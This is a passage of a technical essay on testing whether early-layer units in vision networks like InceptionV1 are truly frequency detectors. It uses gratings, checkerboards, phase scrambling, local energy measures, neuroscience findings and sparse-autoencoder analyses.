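- It does so across patterns, orientations and phases.
- In photographs, its response follows the local energy in that frequency band, and not something that tends to come with it, such as focus, fur, text or colour.
- The weights that lead to the unit explain this behaviour.

The second claim fails for a Gabor filter because the filter's response also depends on orientation. A longer label, such as "vertical stripes with a wavelength of 4 pixels", easily fixes this, but other failures mean that frequency is the wrong word.

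### Equal contrast, and the absence of fine detail

The test for the first claim should present all frequencies at equal contrast, even though the unit never meets that condition in photographs. Otherwise, the test would measure the spectrum of the photographs along with the unit's preference.

A unit that responds to the absence of fine detail can be mislabelled as a low-frequency unit. Suppose its response is $1 - h$, where $h$ is the amount of fine detail and lies between 0 and 1. Fine gratings give a response of 0 and coarse gratings give 1, so the tuning curve looks like that of a low-frequency unit. But plain grey also gives 1, so the unit doesn't need coarse stripes to respond.

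InceptionV1 has a unit of this kind for colour. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-and-white detector in mixed3a whose large weights are almost all negative, and which responds when none of several colours is present. A frequency test should therefore include a blank image and several contrasts. A genuine low-frequency unit responds more strongly as the contrast of a coarse grating increases, while the response of $1-h$ stays the same.

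### Edges and checkerboards

A sharp edge contains all frequencies, so a high-frequency unit responds to it. The kernel $[-1, 2, -1]$ has its highest gain for the finest stripes. After the ReLU, it gives 2 at every light pixel on a row that alternates between 0 and 1. On a row that steps once from 0 to 1, it gives 1 beside the step and 0 everywhere else. A step with twice the contrast would therefore give the same peak response as the stripes. Over a row of 32 pixels, however, the average response is 1 for the stripes and 1/32 for the original step.

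How researchers choose example photographs therefore matters. If they rank crops by the highest response at any position, high-contrast edges may fill the top places even for a plain high-pass filter. Ranking by average response favours areas of fine texture.

In a filter this simple, the same weights detect edges and respond to high frequencies, so "edge detector" and "high-frequency filter" both describe it. The two descriptions conflict only if they predict different responses to the same image, as they do for a checkerboard.

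A checkerboard of 4-pixel squares is the product of two square waves, one horizontal and one vertical, each with a period of 8 pixels. The main component of each is a sine wave, and the product of the two sine waves is

$$\sin\frac{2\pi x}{8}\,\sin\frac{2\pi y}{8} = \frac12\left[\cos\frac{2\pi(x-y)}{8}-\cos\frac{2\pi(x+y)}{8}\right]$$

Both waves on the right run diagonally, with a frequency of $\sqrt{2}/8$, or about 0.177 cycles per pixel, and a wavelength of 5.7 pixels. Together they account for 73% of the pattern's energy around its mean. Every edge in the pattern is vertical or horizontal, but it contains no wave of purely vertical or horizontal stripes because each row of squares cancels the next.

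A unit that responds to vertical edges of either polarity should respond best when the checkerboard is upright. A frequency filter that prefers vertical stripes should respond best when the checkerboard is rotated by 45 degrees, because the rotation makes one of its diagonal waves vertical.

In *Responses of Striate Cortex Cells to Grating and Checkerboard Patterns* (1979), Karen De Valois, Russell De Valois and William Yund tested this on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The cells' preferred orientation for a square checkerboard differed by about 45 degrees from their preferred orientation for a grating, as the frequency account predicts. The wavelength of the diagonal waves, rather than the width of the squares, also predicted which check size the cells preferred.

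These cells could still be detecting edges. A long, linear edge detector would behave the same way, because the light and dark squares along each line would cancel within its receptive field. The experiment is evidence against a detector that combines edges regardless of which side is dark. Oblong checks would make the test stricter, since the angle of the strongest waves depends on the shape of the checks. For checks twice as tall as wide, brightness in those waves varies at about 27 degrees to the horizontal instead of 45.

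The checkerboard test is less clear for small filters than for units with narrower tuning. For the small Gabor from the earlier examples, 3-pixel squares produce diagonal waves close to its preferred wavelength of 4 pixels. The filter's peak response to the upright checkerboard is still about 43% of its response to the turned one, because its blobs in the frequency plane are wide.

### More orientations and more patterns

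A unit's preferred frequency can depend on the orientation at which someone measures it. For a Gabor filter whose window has standard deviations $s$ across the stripes and $t$ along them, the best frequency for gratings turned by an angle $\alpha$ is approximately

$$f_{\text{best}} = f_0\,\frac{s^2\cos\alpha}{s^2\cos^2\alpha+t^2\sin^2\alpha}$$

Turning a grating 20 degrees from a unit's best orientation lowers the unit's preferred frequency by only 6% if its window is round, but by 30% if the window is twice as long as it is wide. Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, pointed out that the receptive-field shapes usually attributed to cortical cells implied that preferred frequency would vary considerably with orientation. They therefore tested cells in cats with a wide range of combinations of frequency and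 orientation. A test that varies frequency only at the best orientation can't detect this variation.

Even a complete grid of gratings covers only one type of pattern. In *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions* (2005), Victor, Mechler and colleagues showed neurons in cats and monkeys two sets of images matched in contrast and frequency content. One set resembled small patches of gratings and checkerboards, the other rings and dartboards. Many neurons responded differently to the two sets, so frequency content can't fully explain their responses. A network unit that did the same would fail the second claim even if its grating curve were perfectly smooth.

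A frequency label can still be useful if a unit's response depends slightly on the pattern's shape. For example, "high frequency" is a reasonable description of a unit that responds 10% less to rings than to a grating of the same frequency and contrast. But if the unit doesn't respond to rings at all, it detects stripes, and its label should be "high-frequency stripes".

### Phase-scrambled photographs

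Phase scrambling gives every wave in a photograph a random phase, which preserves the amplitude spectrum but makes the objects disappear. A unit that responds as strongly to the scrambled picture as to the original can't be a detector of feathers or eyes.

It's tempting to conclude that a unit whose response falls must depend on objects. That doesn't follow, as two very short rows show:

$$1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5$$

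Both rows give brightness relative to mid-grey, and both have an amplitude of exactly 1 at every frequency. Applying the kernel $[1,-2,1]$ with wrap-around turns the first row into 1, −2, 1, 0 and the second into 2, −1, 0, −1. The squares add up to 6 in both cases because the amplitude spectra are equal. When a constant of −1 is added before the ReLU, the first row gives no response and the second gives a response of 1. The responses differ because the waves line up differently in each row, not because either row contains an object.

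Scrambling a whole photograph also moves its fine detail. Suppose a bird fills a quarter of the picture, its feathers contain all the fine detail, and the rest is smooth sky. Scrambling spreads the energy of that detail over four times the area, which halves its local amplitude. If a unit's response is proportional to local amplitude, its peak response halves while its average over the picture doubles. A researcher could therefore conclude that the unit needs feathers or that it responds more strongly to noise, depending on which of the two measures they use.

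Scrambling within windows about as large as the receptive field avoids most of this, although the borders between windows add new edges. Researchers would also need to use many random draws for each photograph and compare the unit with a simple filter that has the same threshold. A larger drop in the unit's response than in the simple filter's would count against a frequency label.

### Local frequency and whole-image frequency

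The problem with the bird comes from the Fourier transform, because each coefficient describes the entire image, while a unit has access only to its receptive field. In *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for classification by training networks on the Fourier coefficients of photographs instead of the pixels. The coefficients and the pixels contain the same information.

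The networks did much worse with coefficients than with pixels. VGG-14, a convolutional network, reached 93.4% accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from pixels and 80.2% from coefficients. With 100 classes, its accuracy was 79.4% from pixels and 50.6% from coefficients.

Harel's team then gave the network frequencies along with their positions, by cutting each photograph into overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels and transforming each patch separately. Accuracy returned almost to its level with pixel input, and it fell steadily as they enlarged the patches toward the full image. An 8-pixel patch separates frequencies only in steps of 28 cycles per image (cpi). They also kept only the largest value in each 4 by 4 block of coefficients, which reduced every patch to four numbers per map. So the network could work well with very coarse frequency information, as long as the input preserved where in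 the picture each frequency occurred.

In another test, they shuffled the coefficients within small blocks of the spectrum, using the same shuffle for every image. They also converted the shuffled spectra back into pictures. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy on ten classes.

| Shuffling in the spectrum | Trained on pixels | Trained on coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 74.2% |
| Within 5 by 5 blocks | 80.4% | 76.6% |
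| Within 8 by 8 blocks | 73.2% | 75.6% |

Shuffling ruins local detail, and accuracy from pixels falls by up to 21 points, while accuracy from coefficients barely changes. Harel and colleagues take this as evidence that the original gap came from missing local features. After shuffling, coefficients beat pixels only for the larger blocks, although Harel and colleagues state the result without that limit.

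Their explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of the architecture. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, which suits photographs because a bird can appear anywhere. In a spectrum, position stands for frequency, so a convolution treats 10 cpi and 100 cpi alike. Shifts are also a problem, because moving a photograph by 4 pixels reverses the sign of a horizontal coefficient at 28 cpi but leaves one at 56 cpi unchanged. The gap persisted in a compact transformer, but that network also begins with a convolution.

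Coefficients gave 69.6%, against 61.2% from pixels, on KTH-TIPS2-b, a collection of close-up photographs of eleven materials such as aluminium foil and brown bread. One texture fills most of each picture, so the spectrum of the whole picture describes any part of it fairly well. In two other collections of textures and materials, many pictures showed whole objects, and pixels still did better on a selection of classes, by 0.6 points in one collection and 6.4 in the other.

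In most photographs, the spectrum varies from one region to another. A frequency label for a unit should therefore refer to the spectrum inside its receptive field, and correlating the unit's response with the spectrum of the whole picture is a poor test of the label.

### Things that come with fine detail

The third claim concerns photographs. A fair measure of the local energy in a band $b$ around position $(x,y)$ is

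$$E_b(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} w(i,j)\,\big[(b*I)(x+i,\,y+j)\big]^2$$

where $b*I$ is the photograph after a band-pass filter and $w$ is a window the size of the receptive field. If the label is right, the unit's response should rise with $E_b$ over thousands of positions, and knowing whether a position shows fur or text should add little to the prediction.

The positions have to include weak and moderate responses, because the strongest responses alone can make a unit look much more specific than it is. To describe features in InceptionV1, Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest observed response into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows the highest-scoring crops and includes tests with synthetic images, but it does not compare responses with local energy across the whole range.

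In natural photographs, fine detail usually appears with other features, so the comparison also needs some unusual pictures that separate them. In the table, "high" means that a unit with the given label should respond.

| Picture | "High frequency" | "In focus" | "Fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant fur, sharp | High | High | High |
| Fur close up, each hair 10 pixels wide | Low | High | High |
| Gravel with the same local energy as the distant fur | High | High | Low |
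| Smooth wall, sharp | Low | High | Low |
| Blurred scene with fine grain added | High | Low | Low |

ImageNet contains many pictures like the first row and few like the last, so the label "high frequency" can look right for a fur detector. Mislabelling is a risk in these layers. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* mentions unit 372 in mixed3b, which an automatic labelling method matched most closely to cats but which seems to detect whiskers that point left. The same layer has units that detect fur parting in a particular direction, which no measure of energy in a frequency band could describe.

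Fur contains fine detail, so a unit that responds to it could be labeled either a fur detector or a fine-detail detector. Gravel with equal energy in every frequency band and orientation can distinguish the two. If the unit responds much more strongly to the fur than to the gravel, frequency doesn't fully describe its response.

The strength of the relationship between frequency and response matters as well as its direction. For most of the modelled mouse neurons, the relationship was in the expected direction, but median frequency still predicted their responses to photographs poorly.

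### What the weights can explain

For a first-layer unit, the kernel's transform is enough to check the fourth claim. Beyond the first layer, kernels slide over maps of earlier responses, so their frequency describes how those responses vary from place to place. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) breaks the 3 by 3 kernels of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 into cosine patterns and finds that most of their energy lies in the three lowest, which are the average and the two gradients. Because most of these kernels are in later layers, this finding doesn't show that the networks mostly look for coarse patterns in the image.

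The toy high-low frequency detector is a good example. Its Sobel kernel puts 89% of its energy into a single gradient pattern, so it counts as a low-frequency kernel. When applied to a map of fine texture, it detects where the texture stops.

An explanation from weights therefore depends on descriptions of what the inputs respond to, which are hypotheses too. These descriptions can be traced back to the pixels, where a kernel's Fourier transform gives its frequency response directly, so the explanation isn't circular. But each ReLU along the way makes the explanation more approximate. A unit's tuning and its weights can also point to different descriptions. For conv2d2 unit 181, the texture-contrast unit, the evidence supports "contributes to high-frequency detection" better than "is a high-frequency unit".

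### Whether the unit is the right thing to label

All of this assumes that individual units are the right things to label. Olah and his co-authors were cautious about that in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, which covers 1,056 units and describes its families as ad hoc groupings made by people. They suspected that some families were real, but called many others "categories of convenience" or had little confidence in them. Some units had an article to themselves, and others got a few minutes of inspection. They compared the exercise to Mendeleev arranging the elements before anyone had a theory of why the arrangement worked, and left open whether a better grouping exists.

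Some frequency families need more of this caution than others. Tuning curves, a circuit and counterparts in other networks all support the description of high-low frequency detectors. "Low frequency" in conv2d1 is closer to a convenient name for grouping units, since the overview gives no tuning curves for that family.

A layer can represent frequency precisely without containing any unit that responds to frequency alone. Suppose one unit outputs $h + c$ and another outputs $h - c$, where $h$ is the amount of fine detail and $c$ is the strength of some colour contrast. Each unit mixes two unrelated properties, but the next layer can recover $h$ exactly by giving each unit a weight of one half and adding the results.

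Independent component analysis, which Dey and colleagues used to recover frequency, angle and phase as directions in conv2d0, could in principle find such a sum. But the way they turned directions into pictures weakens the result a little. They optimised each picture to produce the same pattern of responses at every position, which yields a repeating texture, and frequency is easy to see in a repeating texture. They also built the pictures from waves with equal energy at every frequency. When they optimised the pixels directly, the pictures looked like noise. A direction that combined frequency with something visible only at one place, such as the end of a line, might have looked like a pure frequency direction.

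Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to split conv2d1 unit 44 into several features, which a single frequency label would have hidden. The unit's brightness gradients and complex Gabors belong in different parts of the spectrum, so a tuning curve for the whole unit would average several preferences.

A second example from Gorton's autoencoders is more closely related to the high-low frequency detectors. Unit 376 of mixed3b, a boundary unit that receives input from these detectors, responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to divide it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Similarly, a detector that seems to respond to fine detail beside coarse content in general might combine several features, perhaps one for sharp fur against blur and another for text on a plain surface.

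Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of high-low frequency detectors. The closest candidates all stop short:

- Gorton trained an autoencoder on the branch of mixed3a that contains the detectors, but the features she describes do not include theirs. Her later experiments, on other layers, also found many features spread over several branches, which an autoencoder for one branch can't fully recover.
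- Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, cites the detectors as a family of rotated copies, but analyses the following layer, mixed3b.
- Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, covers mixed4a to mixed4e and reports features for colours, animal parts and poses. He doesn't discuss the four larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a.

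The crosscoder paper gives decent evidence that the families in the catalogue are real and not invented. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes a layer's responses to one image and predicts its responses to rotated and mirrored versions too. Two features count as similar if some rotation or reflection turns one into the other. On mixed3b, the resulting clusters largely matched the catalogue's families and were more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. But the method groups rotated copies by design, so the result is stronger evidence about orientation than about frequency.

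The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its settings. Gorton examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations and found three features in it, one for each curve and one for both. As she raised the penalty that keeps features sparse, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. Frequency could be even harder to divide into features because it varies continuously. An autoencoder might split it into three bands or ten, depending on its size and penalty, and neither number would be a fact about the network.

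An autoencoder feature needs to pass the same four tests as a unit before it is labeled by frequency. If the feature passes and the original unit failed, it is better to label the feature.

### Scale, texture and blur

"Scale" is sometimes a better word than "frequency". For a grating, scale and wavelength give the same information, but a detector of small circles works at a fine scale and may not respond to fine stripes. "Scale" can also refer to the size of the receptive field. The larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a compare larger areas, but the detail they respond to could be just as fine as in mixed3a. One way to test for scale would be to add resizing to the crosscoder's rotations and reflections, as the crosscoder paper suggests. Doubling a picture's size halves every frequency in cycles per pixel, which is a drop of one octave, so units tuned an octave apart should turn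 out to be resized copies of each other.

"Texture" is the better word when a response depends on how waves combine as well as on their energy. A page of small print and its phase-scrambled version have the same spectrum, so a unit that responds only to the print isn't a frequency unit. Hatch units, with their crossing stripes, are another case. The catalogue's label "high-frequency textures" in conv2d2 uses both words, which is reasonable if the units respond to many fine patterns but not all.

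The word "blur" implies that a lens or a moving camera has removed detail that the scene contained. A smooth wall in focus also lacks fine detail, and a network that receives only pixels may be unable to tell it from a blurred image. Outlines sometimes provide a clue, because blur turns them into gradual ramps from dark to light, while a blank wall has no outline. Some later layers may use such clues. Dey and colleagues mention earlier work that found a path through the responses of mixed4c along which foliage became more or less blurred.

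*High-Low Frequency Detectors* connects its units to bokeh, the look of an out-of-focus background in a photograph, but "frequency" describes them better because they also respond to brushed metal and watermarks. To narrow down what the detectors' coarse side responds to, one could place a blank patch, a blurred outline and a sharp, coarse grating in turn beside the same fine texture. If the grating and the outline strengthen the response but the blank patch doesn't, the detector responds to low frequencies. If only the outline does, it responds to blur. If all three strengthen the response equally, the coarse side only has to lack fine detail.
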